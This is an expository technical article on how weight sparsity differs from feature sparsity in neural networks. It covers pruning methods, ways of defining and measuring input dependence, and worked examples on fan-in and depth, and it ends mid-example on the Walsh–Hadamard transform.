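# Weight sparsity and feature sparsity in neural networks: when pruning makes an output depend on fewer inputs

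## Two things called sparsity

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers by repeated multiplication and addition. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training on examples sets their values. Researchers call a network sparse in two senses. Weight sparsity is the share of its weights that are exactly zero, so a network is 98% sparse when 98% of its weights are zero. Feature sparsity means that an output depends on few of the available inputs.

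Engineers usually want weight sparsity, because zero weights can make a network smaller and reduce the compute it needs. People who want to understand a network's decisions more often want feature sparsity, because a diagnosis based on five blood values looks easier to check than one based on five hundred. The two are easy to confuse because they are the same in a network with a single layer and a single output.

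### Layers, inputs and features

Most of the arithmetic in a network happens in layers of the form

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer and $W$ is the weight matrix, with one row for each output and one column for each input. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight of input $j$ in output $i$. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each output. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a nonlinearity such as ReLU, a stack of layers collapses into one linear layer. Many language models use smoother variants of ReLU, which shrink small values without setting them to exactly zero.

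Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The next layer takes these activations as input, so the meaning of "input" depends on the layer. The first layer's inputs are the model inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and the second layer's inputs are the first layer's activations.

A feature is any quantity, at any depth in the network, that a later computation takes as input. It can be a pixel, a neuron's activation, or a learned direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of many activations). Tasou and colleagues use the word about this broadly, for the colour values of a pixel, the numbers that represent a word, and the inputs and outputs of a fully connected layer (one in which every input has a weight to every output). The claim "this output uses twelve features" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which features are meant. A unit in the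 tenth layer may take input from only twelve neurons in the ninth, even though those twelve together depend on every pixel in the image.

### Pruning

Pruning means setting weights of a trained network to zero, often with further training afterwards to recover accuracy. The oldest rule still in common use is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold (a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights), retrained the remaining weights, then repeated both steps. This reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall when about a third of the connections were left, rather than about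 a tenth.

A weight's magnitude is a crude guide to whether it can be pruned, because its effect also depends on the number it multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a neuron that has two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $w_1$ is the smaller weight. Magnitude pruning always removes $w_1$. But if $x_1$ is usually far larger than $x_2$, $w_1x_1$ may contribute more to $y$ than $w_2x_2$, and removing $w_2$ would do less damage. Inputs do differ this much in large language models, where a handful of internal features are about 100 times larger than the typical one.

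The method that Sun and colleagues propose, Wanda, scores each weight by its own size times the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

The second factor is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over a small sample of text, 128 sequences in the paper's experiments. Wanda then compares scores only within a row (the weights entering the same output) and removes the same fraction of weights from every row, without retraining. With half its weights removed, LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 54.2% accuracy over seven tasks with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% for the intact model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, Wanda reduced accuracy only from 67.0% to 66.7%.

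Because Wanda compares weights row by row, every output in a layer keeps the same number of nonzero incoming weights, called its fan-in. A rule that ranks all the weights of a layer together can leave one output with hundreds of incoming weights and another with almost none. Sun and colleagues found that row-by-row comparison worked better for language models, even with plain magnitude pruning, but saw no such advantage in image classifiers.

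The share of weights that can be pruned varies a lot between kinds of network. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, put the practical limit for pruning individual weights of language models at around 50%, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity was 5.47 before pruning. Pruning with Wanda raised it to 7.79 at 50% sparsity, 15.3 at 60% and 214.9 at 70%, by which point the model is close to useless. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, produce language models with far more zeros by a different procedure, which forces most weights to zero during training so that each neuron has few connections.

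### What engineers gain from the zeros

Memory is often the first constraint. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes pruning a 12-billion-parameter model to run on a graphics processor (GPU) with 22 GiB of memory. The original weights alone took up 22.9 GiB, so NVIDIA scored whole components of the model and removed the least useful ones.

Saving energy is a related motive, since fetching a weight from memory takes more energy than multiplying by it. On the chips that Han and colleagues considered, fetching one 32-bit number from off-chip memory took 640 picojoules and multiplying it took 3.7. A network with a billion connections, run 20 times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, well beyond what a typical phone could supply at the time.

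The third motive is speed, which depends as much on the position of the zeros as on their number. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights with low scores, leaving zeros scattered over the matrix. Structured pruning removes whole groups, such as all the weights leaving one neuron, which leaves a smaller matrix. N:M pruning is a compromise that keeps at most N of every M consecutive weights. NVIDIA's recent processors have circuits for the 2:4 pattern.

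Scattered zeros can increase memory use, because the computer has to record where the surviving weights are. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) compares storage sizes when half the weights are kept. A standard sparse format, which stores a column number beside each surviving weight, takes about 1.50 times as much memory as the original matrix. The 2:4 pattern takes 0.5625 times as much, and removing whole groups takes 0.50. The 2:4 figure can be reconstructed for 16-bit weights by adding 0.50 for the remaining half of the values to 4/64 for the four position bits needed by each group of four weights.

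Running times follow a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues report that at around 50% unstructured sparsity, every earlier GPU routine for sparse matrices was slower than ordinary multiplication with the zeros left in. They report that their own storage format is the first to beat ordinary multiplication on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Structured pruning speeds up models more easily. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on a consumer graphics card, LLaMA-7B ran 1.36 times as fast at 20% sparsity and 2.20 times as fast at 50%.

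All of these figures describe how many weights remain and how they are arranged. They don't directly measure how many inputs each output uses. A 2:4 matrix, for example, saves the same memory whether or not every input still affects every decision.

### Why a single layer hides the difference

Take a linear layer with three inputs, two outputs, and no bias or ReLU:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{aligned} y_1 &= 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 \\ y_2 &= x_1 + 4x_2 - 2x_3 \end{aligned}$$

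Raising $x_j$ by one changes $y_i$ by $W_{ij}$, so $y_i$ depends on $x_j$ exactly when $W_{ij}$ is nonzero. The number of inputs that an output depends on is therefore the number of nonzero weights in its row. In a layer with $n$ inputs and sparsity $s$, the average output depends on $n(1-s)$ inputs.

Even in this tiny example, though, there is something the count misses. Suppose magnitude pruning removes a third of the weights. The two smallest are the $-1$ and the $1$, which leaves

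$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output now uses two inputs, but the layer as a whole still needs all three, because $y_1$ uses $x_1$ and $x_3$ while $y_2$ uses $x_2$ and $x_3$.

Now apply Wanda to the original matrix, and suppose that the three inputs have sizes 10, 10 and 1 on the sample data. The scores are 30, 10 and 2 in the first row and 10, 40 and 2 in the second. Removing the lowest score from each row gives

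$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sparsity is the same as before, one third, and so is the fan-in of each output. But the third column is empty, and nobody needs to measure $x_3$ any more. A zero in row $i$, column $j$ removes input $j$ from output $i$ alone. To remove input $j$ from the model, the whole column has to be zero. (The input sizes in this example were picked to produce an empty column; Wanda has no rule that aims for one.)

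The same condition applies to units inside a network. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the model inputs as another layer of neurons, which makes deleting an input nearly the same problem as pruning a neuron. In both cases, all the outgoing weights must reach zero together. A method that pushes weights towards zero one at a time achieves this only by chance, so they prefer the network whose zeros fall in groups when two networks are equally sparse. Some papers give each input a row of the weight matrix instead of a column, and the condition then applies to rows.

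### From one layer to several

Papers on input selection explicitly aim for feature sparsity. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) uses the term in its subtitle. It aims to select inputs for the entire network and treats sparse weights only as a means to do so. *EntryPrune* (2024) formally defines the task as choosing $K$ of the available inputs so that a model restricted to them has the lowest possible error. For a neural network, this means limiting how many inputs may keep any nonzero weight in the first layer.

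These methods descend from the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so drives many of them to exactly zero. A regression with one output has a weight matrix with one row, so each input has only one weight, and setting that weight to zero discards the input. The habit of taking "sparse" to mean "uses few inputs" probably comes largely from the Lasso.

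People often expect sparse networks to be easier to interpret, as Zhang (2026) observes in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) claim more cautiously that sparse weights make the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse, but that single neurons may be no easier to understand. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, trace reports of better interpretability to early networks with tens or hundreds of parameters, and leave open whether the benefit carries over to networks with millions.

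A larger example shows where the single-layer intuition goes wrong. Take a network with 1,000 model inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and one output:

$$f(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)).$$

Ignoring biases, $W_1$ and $W_2$ have 1,000,000 weights each and $W_3$ has 1,000, for a total of 2,001,000. Pruning each matrix to 98% sparsity leaves 40,020 weights. The average fan-in is then 20 in every layer, but the output can depend on more than 20 inputs because each unit feeding into it combines values from several units in the layer before.

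The output depends directly on 20 activations of the second hidden layer. Each of these depends on about 20 units of the first hidden layer, and each of those units depends on about 20 model inputs. A zero in $W_2$ removes the connection between two hidden units, but a model input may still affect the output through other units. The 98% figure alone therefore does not determine how many of the 1,000 model inputs the output depends on.

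Conversely, an output can depend on few inputs even when the network keeps many of its weights. If we remove every weight in 980 of the 1,000 columns of $W_1$ and leave all other weights unchanged, the output can depend on at most 20 model inputs. But 1,021,000 weights remain, so the network is only 49% sparse.

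## What it means for an output to depend on an input

In the last example, the output depends on at most 20 model inputs, and possibly fewer. A path of nonzero weights lets an input affect the output, but the effects of several paths can cancel, appear only at unusual input values, or be too small to matter. Counting the inputs therefore requires a definition of "depends on", and the definitions in use can give very different counts for the same network.

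### Structural, functional and local dependence

Take a network with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and one output $y = f(x)$. The $x_j$ can be model inputs or the features entering a later layer, in which case $f$ is the computation from that layer onwards.

The output depends structurally on $x_j$ if at least one path of nonzero weights leads from $x_j$ to $y$. Nobody has to trace the paths one by one to check this. Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, a method for inferring from data which variables influence which others, multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path and add up the results over all paths. With $L$ weight matrices, a single matrix product gives all of these sums:

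$$C = |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|.$$

The entry $C_{kj}$ is zero exactly when every path from input $j$ to output $k$ contains a zero weight. Training tends to produce entries that are tiny instead of zero, so the method removes an input once its entries sum to less than 0.0001.

Functional dependence concerns what the network computes, whatever its wiring. The output depends functionally on $x_j$ if changing $x_j$ alone changes $y$ for at least one setting of the other inputs. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, state the opposite case formally. Write $x_{-j}$ for all the inputs except $x_j$. Then $y$ does not depend on $x_j$ if some function $g$ satisfies

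$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

"Every $x$" includes settings that no real example will ever have, which causes trouble later on.

The output depends locally on $x_j$ at a given example if a slight change in $x_j$ changes $y$. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost every example, and at those examples the output depends locally on $x_j$ exactly when the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is nonzero. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives for every output and input.

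### Why the implications run one way

For any network built from layers like those above,

$$\text{no path} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no functional dependence} \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = 0 \text{ everywhere}.$$

We prove the first implication layer by layer, calling a unit reachable if a path of nonzero weights leads to it from $x_j$. An unreachable unit in the first hidden layer has a zero weight on $x_j$, so its value does not change with $x_j$. An unreachable unit $i$ in a later layer sums terms $W_{ik}h_k$. In each term, either $W_{ik}$ is zero or $h_k$ is unreachable, because otherwise the path to $h_k$ would continue to unit $i$. Unreachable units in the previous layer do not change with $x_j$, so neither do these terms, their sum, or its ReLU. The same argument applies at the output, so an unreachable $y$ is constant in $x_j$.

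The other implication follows from the definition of a derivative. If changing $x_j$ alone never changes $f$, then $f(x + \varepsilon e_j) - f(x) = 0$ for every $\varepsilon$, where $e_j$ is a unit step in input $j$. Dividing by $\varepsilon \neq 0$ and letting $\varepsilon \to 0$ gives $\partial f / \partial x_j = 0$.

Writing the derivative as a sum over paths shows how the reverse implications can fail. In a ReLU network,

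$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \Big(\prod_{w \in p} w\Big)\Big(\prod_{u \in p} s_u(x)\Big),$$

where $w$ runs over the weights on the path and $u$ over its hidden units. The slope $s_u(x)$ is 1 if the unit is active at $x$ and 0 if its ReLU has set it to zero. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the gradient used in training. If a group of neurons has only zero weights to and from the rest of the network, those weights receive zero gradient, so gradient descent never reconnects the group.

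The sum can be zero even when the input has a path to the output. This happens when the nonzero terms cancel, or when every path runs through a unit that is off for this example.

### Cancelling paths

The smallest case of cancellation has two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 = x_2.$$

Two paths lead from $x_1$ to $y$, one through each hidden unit, yet $y$ does not depend on $x_1$. Multiplying the weight matrices gives $(0, 1)$, the correct effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, while multiplying their absolute values gives the total path strengths, $C = (2, 1)$. By total path strength, the irrelevant input looks twice as important as the relevant one.

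Pruning the weight from $h_2$ to $y$ changes the output to $y = h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The number of zeros among the network's six weights rises from one to two, and so does the number of inputs that $y$ depends on. Pruning can increase functional dependence in this way because the removed weight may have been cancelling an input's effect through another path, but it cannot increase structural dependence because it never creates a path.

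An ordinary pruning rule could make this mistake. All the nonzero weights here have magnitude 1, so magnitude pruning ranks them equally. Wanda does worse because it ranks each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $h_1$ has typical size $\sqrt{2}$ and $h_2$ has typical size 1, so using Wanda to prune half the weights entering $y$ removes the one from $h_2$.

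This network can be pruned safely by cutting both weights leaving $x_1$. That gives $h_1 = x_2$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = x_2$, as before. Cutting only one of them changes $y$ to $x_2 - x_1$ or $x_2 + x_1$, depending on which is cut. *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (Zheng, Dan and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that any function a multilayer network can compute without depending on input $k$ can also be computed by a network whose first-layer weights from $k$ are all zero. A step in a proof in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) shows why. If $y$ does not depend on an input, replacing that input with zero leaves $y$ unchanged, and this has the same effect as zeroing all the weights from that input.

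The example used no ReLU. If both hidden units have a ReLU, the cancellation is still exact for inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness. But at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden units are 1 and 0, so $y$ is 1 instead of 2. The range of values allowed for $x_1$ therefore determines whether $y$ depends on it.

Exact cancellation is probably rare in trained networks, since the weights would have to satisfy an equation exactly. Near-cancellation occurs more easily, since a network may well learn to subtract one quantity from another, and pruning one of the two terms does the same kind of damage.

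Papers sometimes treat a path from an input to an output as if it guaranteed that the input affects the output. In *Deep Expander Networks*, Prabhu, Varma and Namboodiri (2017) design image classifiers with sparse random connections and state a theorem that every output neuron is "sensitive" to every input once the network is deep enough. The proof finds a path from every input to every output. Such a path establishes structural dependence and makes sensitivity likely unless the weights are specially arranged, but it doesn't guarantee sensitivity. In their introduction, they more carefully require only that output nodes have the capacity to be sensitive.

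Overcounting inputs is harmless for some purposes. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) speeds up the calculation of Jacobians by first finding which entries could be nonzero. For each number in the computation, the method keeps a list of the inputs behind it, and it merges two numbers' lists when they are added or subtracted. The lists hold no values, so the method cannot detect when two equal quantities cancel. An extra input on a list only adds some computing time here, but it would mislead someone who read the list as an explanation of the output.

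### The maximum of $n$ numbers

Let $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A ReLU network can compute $y$ by repeatedly using the identity $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$.

At the inputs $(3, 7, 5)$, the maximum is 7 and its derivatives are $(0, 1, 0)$. Raising $x_1$ from 3 to 4 doesn't change the output, but raising it to 9 makes the output 9. So the maximum depends functionally on all $n$ inputs, but away from ties it depends locally on only one. At a tie such as $(7, 7, 5)$, raising either 7 raises the output, but lowering only one of them doesn't change it, so the derivatives with respect to those two inputs don't exist.

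ReLU is the maximum of a number and zero, so every hidden unit adds some local sparsity of this kind. Hill and Dalle can detect it by tracking the actual values along with the lists of inputs. Their global analysis takes less computation. It leaves out the values and so has to count both arguments of every maximum, but its result holds for all input values.

The right count of inputs depends on the question. Suppose a lender's model outputs the largest of 50 risk scores. If an applicant asks why their risk is so high, the answer can mention just the largest score, but a regulator who asks which scores the model uses needs all 50. The largest score alone also doesn't fully explain the output. If it is 7, the output must be at least 7, but ruling out a higher output requires the other 49 scores.

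One way to get from the applicant's answer to the regulator's is to average over examples. *Kernel-Based Differentiable Learning of Non-Parametric Directed Acyclic Graphical Models* (2024) measures dependence on $x_j$ by the root-mean-square derivative over the data,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f(x^{(i)})}{\partial x_j}\right)^2},$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$th of $N$ examples. For the maximum of 100 independent inputs with the same distribution, each input is the largest in about one example in 100. The measure then comes to about 0.1 for every input, so all of them register even though only one matters at a time.

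As the maximum shows, a zero derivative at one example does not rule out dependence. But Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues prove that a continuously differentiable function on all real inputs is independent of $x_j$ exactly when its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is zero everywhere. The same is true of ReLU networks, because their output is continuous and made of linear pieces. If every piece is flat in $x_j$, changing $x_j$ cannot change the output.

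A function can have a zero derivative wherever the derivative exists and still depend on its input, but only if the function jumps. Rounding, the standard example, has a zero derivative except at its jumps, yet 0.2 rounds to 0 and 0.8 rounds to 1. A program that relies on derivatives will therefore report that a rounded number does not depend on the original. Researchers also can't check the derivative at every possible input, so they usually know only that it is close to zero at the examples they tried.

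### How small an effect counts

The number of inputs that an output counts as depending on can vary greatly with the threshold, as in convolutional networks. Each unit in these networks takes input from a small patch of the layer before. With ten layers of 3×3 patches, each final unit has a path from a square of 21×21 pixels, or 441 model inputs. In the simplest case, with equal weights and no ReLU, the derivative for a pixel is proportional to its number of paths. A corner pixel has one path and the centre pixel has about 80 million. Of the 441 pixels, 193 have a derivative above 1% of the largest, and 101 are above 10%.

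*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases influence follows this sort of bell curve, so the pixels with a real effect fill only part of the region with a path to the output. Researchers choose how large an effect must be to count. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which trains networks to simulate changes in the fine structure of materials, counts pixels whose derivative is above 1% of the largest. That cutoff is reasonable, but a 10% cutoff would nearly halve the count in the idealised network above.

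The same issue arises with learned features inside language models. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train two sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One works on a layer's inputs and the other on its outputs, with a penalty that favours a sparse Jacobian between the two sets of features. The derivatives between active features are never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.01.

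They also checked whether these local measurements hold for larger changes. In Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, they lowered one input feature at a time by 1, a large step given that the median active value was 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount expected from the derivative. This is good evidence that small derivatives in this model mean small effects, at least among active features. It doesn't cover features that were off to begin with. The method sets their derivatives to zero, so it misses the effect of switching one on.

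Even a well-chosen threshold on derivatives can give the wrong impression, because derivatives carry no information about how the inputs vary together. Consider

$$y = x_1 + 0.001\,(x_2 + x_3 + \dots + x_{1001}),$$

where every input has variance 1. The derivatives are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.001 for each of the rest, so a 1% threshold counts a single input.

If all the inputs are independent, that is a fair description. The 1,000 small terms have a combined variance of $1000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.001$, about 0.1% of the total. But suppose $x_2, \dots, x_{1001}$ are all copies of one variable $z$ that is independent of $x_1$. Their sum is then $0.001 \times 1000\,z = z$, which has variance 1 and accounts for half the variance of $y$. More generally, if each pair of small inputs has correlation $\rho$, the small terms have a combined variance of $0.001 + 0.999\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 brings their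 share of the total to about 9%.

The weights and the Jacobian are the same in all three cases. The derivatives are also the same at every example, so averaging them over the data would not distinguish the cases. Counting the inputs that matter therefore requires a threshold, a data distribution, and considering inputs in groups as well as individually.

When the small inputs are exact copies, we cannot tell from the data which of them the output depends on. The function $x_1 + x_2$ would give the same output as the original function on every example. Dinh and Ho exclude perfectly correlated inputs like these by assuming that every combination of input values in the allowed region can occur. Their proof that a particular training penalty finds the right inputs relies on this assumption, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph come close to violating.

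### Measuring dependence by ablation

Ablation tests dependence by intervening. The experimenter replaces $x_j$ by some other value $r$, leaves the other inputs alone, and records the change in output:

$$\Delta_j(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j = r).$$

Zero ablation sets $r$ to 0, and mean ablation sets $r$ to the average of $x_j$ over a dataset. Resampling ablation takes $r$ from another random example. If the replacement changes $y$ on any example, $y$ depends functionally on $x_j$, because two settings that differ only in $x_j$ gave different outputs. If the replacement never changes $y$, $y$ may still depend on $x_j$, because the experimenter may not have tried a value that matters.

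Ablation's main advantage over the derivative is that it can measure the effect of a large change. It is also a standard tool for finding circuits, the small parts of a network that suffice for one behaviour. Farnik and colleagues describe how researchers replace activations at chosen sites to find which connections matter for a task. Testing each connection this way takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use a linear approximation instead, which, like the derivative, can be inaccurate for large changes.

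Ablating inputs one at a time can miss the effect of a group. In the weighted sum, mean-ablating any one small input changes $y$ by a mean square of 0.000001, whether or not the inputs are copies. Ablating all 1,000 together changes it by a mean square of 0.001 if they are independent and 1 if they are copies. Single ablations can also miss inputs that back each other up. In the maximum of $(7, 7, 5)$, replacing one 7 with a smaller number has no effect, but replacing both lowers the maximum.

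The choice of replacement value can create a misleading effect. Let $y = |x|$, which a ReLU network computes as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and suppose that $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The output is 1 on every example. Mean ablation replaces $x$ with its mean, 0, which never occurs in the data, and the output drops to 0. The measured effect is large even though $x$ makes no difference to the output on any real example. Resampling replaces $x$ with $+1$ or $-1$, so the output stays at 1 and the measured effect on this data is correctly zero.

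Resampling has the same weakness when inputs are correlated. Let $y = |x_1 - x_2|$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and again either $+1$ or $-1$, so the output is 0 on all the data. Resampling $x_1$ alone produces a mismatched pair half the time, which changes the output to 2. This result is correct in the sense that the function does depend on $x_1$, but it describes behaviour on combinations that never occur in the data. A trained network's response to such combinations may be close to arbitrary, since nothing in training constrained it. Many language models also rescale each layer's activations to a standard size, so removing some activations can alter the rest.

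### Words

Inputs such as words pose a different problem because, unlike a pixel's brightness, they can't change by a small amount. Language models first convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the derivative is taken with respect to those numbers. A small change to the embedding of "good" generally produces numbers that aren't the embedding of any word.

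A simplified case shows how far the derivative can mislead. Suppose that a model represents "good" by $x = 1$ and "bad" by $x = -1$, and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 1) - 1.$$

The output is 1 for "good" and $-1$ for "bad", so the word determines it. But the derivative is zero at both words, because the function is flat around each of them and changes only between them. A Jacobian measured on real text would therefore show no dependence on the word.

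Deleting a word shifts the words after it. Replacing the word avoids this problem but requires choosing a replacement. In "the film was not good", deleting "not" moves "good" forward and reverses the meaning. Replacing "not" with "very" also reverses the meaning, but replacing it with "never" may change little. All three are legitimate tests of whether the output depends on the fourth word, and they can give different answers.

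### Keeping only the top $k$ inputs

Another measure is how much accuracy remains after keeping the $k$ inputs that rank highest by some score and replacing the rest with zero or their means. Unlike a count of derivatives, this measure depends on the data distribution. For example, suppose the weighted sum above is a classifier that outputs the sign of $y$, and the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero. Keeping only $x_1$ gives the same answer as the full model on 99% of examples if the small inputs are independent, but on only 75% if they are copies of one another.

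Accuracy can still miss large changes in the output, since a score can change a lot without changing the predicted class. Ranking inputs individually can also fail when they matter only in combination. If the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is independently on half the time, either switch alone predicts the answer no better than chance. A method that rates inputs one at a time would therefore rank both last.

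Retraining the model after the cut can also change the result. In the example with copies, keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ without retraining leaves agreement at about 75%, because the weight on $x_2$ is still 0.001. Retraining can raise that weight to 1 and restore the output exactly. This shows that the two inputs contain enough information for the task, and input-selection methods such as *EntryPrune* are designed to find such inputs. However, the original model still depends on 1,001 inputs.

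## How a network with few weights can still use every input

The 98% sparse example network has three weight matrices and a fan-in of about 20, so the output could depend on up to $20 \times 20 \times 20 = 8{,}000$ model inputs. The model has only 1,000, so the low fan-in does not prevent the output from using all of them.

### The limit set by fan-in and depth

The same counting works for any network. Suppose that no unit has more than $k$ nonzero incoming weights, and that $L$ weight matrices lie between the $n$ model inputs and the output. Then the output depends on at most

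$$\min(n,\; k^L)$$

model inputs. To see why, count backwards from the output. At most $k$ units one matrix back have a path to it. If at most $k^m$ units have a path to it $m$ matrices back, each has at most $k$ incoming weights, so at most $k^{m+1}$ units have a path one matrix further back. Reaching the model inputs takes $L$ steps.

The limit applies to structural dependence, and so also to functional and local dependence. Pruning never raises the limit, but removing a weight that cancelled the effect of another path can make the output depend on an input it did not depend on before.

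A low fan-in $k$ guarantees that an output depends on few of the $n$ inputs only when $k^L$ is well below $n$. With three matrices and 1,000 inputs, a fan-in of 4 limits the output to 64 inputs, while a fan-in of 10 allows all 1,000. With ten matrices, even a fan-in of 2 allows all 1,000, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Ordinary pruned language models have a fan-in far too high for this guarantee. At 50% sparsity, a layer with 4,096 inputs, a common width in models with 7 billion parameters, still has a fan-in of about 2,048, so the limit for two such layers is over four million. Many networks also add each layer's input to its output, which gives every unit an extra link to its own earlier value and raises the limit to $(k+1)^L$.

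Fan-in and depth also restrict which functions a network can compute. *On the expressivity of sparse maxout networks* (2025) studies networks whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. It concludes that for any fixed depth and fan-in, a fully connected network with two hidden layers can represent functions that the sparse networks cannot. One reason is that an output of a sparse network with fan-in $k$ and depth $L$ can depend on at most $k^L$ inputs, while a fully connected network can use more.

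### Pruning the example network at random

The limit of $k^L$ inputs is a worst case in which no two units share an input. Units in real networks often share inputs, so the output is connected to fewer than $k^L$ of them. This number is easier to estimate when weights are pruned at random.

Suppose that each weight survives with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that $r$ units in some layer have a path to the output. A unit in the layer below has no path through them only if pruning removed all $r$ of its weights to those units, which happens with probability $(1-p)^r$. With $n$ units in the layer below, the expected number that do have a path is

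$$r' = n\bigl(1 - (1-p)^r\bigr).$$

Applying the formula three times, starting from the single output ($r = 1$), gives the approximate number of model inputs that the output reaches. At 98% sparsity, $p = 0.02$. The first step gives $1000 \times 0.02 = 20$, the second gives $1000(1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 332$, and the third gives $1000(1 - 0.98^{332}) \approx 999$.

| Sparsity | Average fan-in $k$ | Second-layer units reached | First-layer units reached | Model inputs reached | $k^3$ |
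|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 332 | 999 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 96 | 617 | 1,000 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 5 | 25 | 117 | 125 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 98% of the weights are removed at random, the output still depends on all but about one in a thousand inputs. The number of inputs it depends on falls sharply only between 98% and 99.9% sparsity. At 99.5%, overlap has little effect, so the estimate is close to $k^3$. At 99.9%, each unit has about one incoming weight left.

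These values approximate averages over random masks, and a particular mask can differ a lot. At 99.5% sparsity, the output has five incoming weights on average. The same formula gives about 72 model inputs if the output has three incoming weights and about 179 if it has eight. The formula also slightly overstates the true average, because it levels off as $r$ grows and each step uses the average $r$ from the previous step.

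At 99.9% sparsity, random masks connect the output to one input on average. About 63% of them break every path from the inputs to the output, which makes the output constant. The rest connect the output to 2.7 inputs on average. A mask that kept exactly one weight per unit would have the same sparsity but would always connect the output to exactly one input.

Here too, an input can have a path to the output without affecting it. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative values, because they have passed through a ReLU. If the unit has no bias and all its incoming weights are negative, it always outputs zero. With random signs, this happens to one unit in 32 when the fan-in is 5, and to about one in a million when it is 20.

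More layers make up for fewer weights per layer. If the 99.5% sparse network had six weight matrices instead of three, each with 1,000 inputs, the estimate would rise from 117 inputs to 989. Magnitude pruning and Wanda don't choose weights at random, so these numbers are a baseline for comparison and not a prediction for trained networks pruned with those methods.

### An exact case: the Walsh–Hadamard transform

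Random masks waste some connections by reaching the same input twice. The Walsh–Hadamard transform, which turns $n$ numbers into $n$ sums and differences of all of them, has a sparse form that wastes none. For $n = 4$ the transform is

$$H_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry is zero, so every output uses every input. But the matrix is also a product of two sparser ones:

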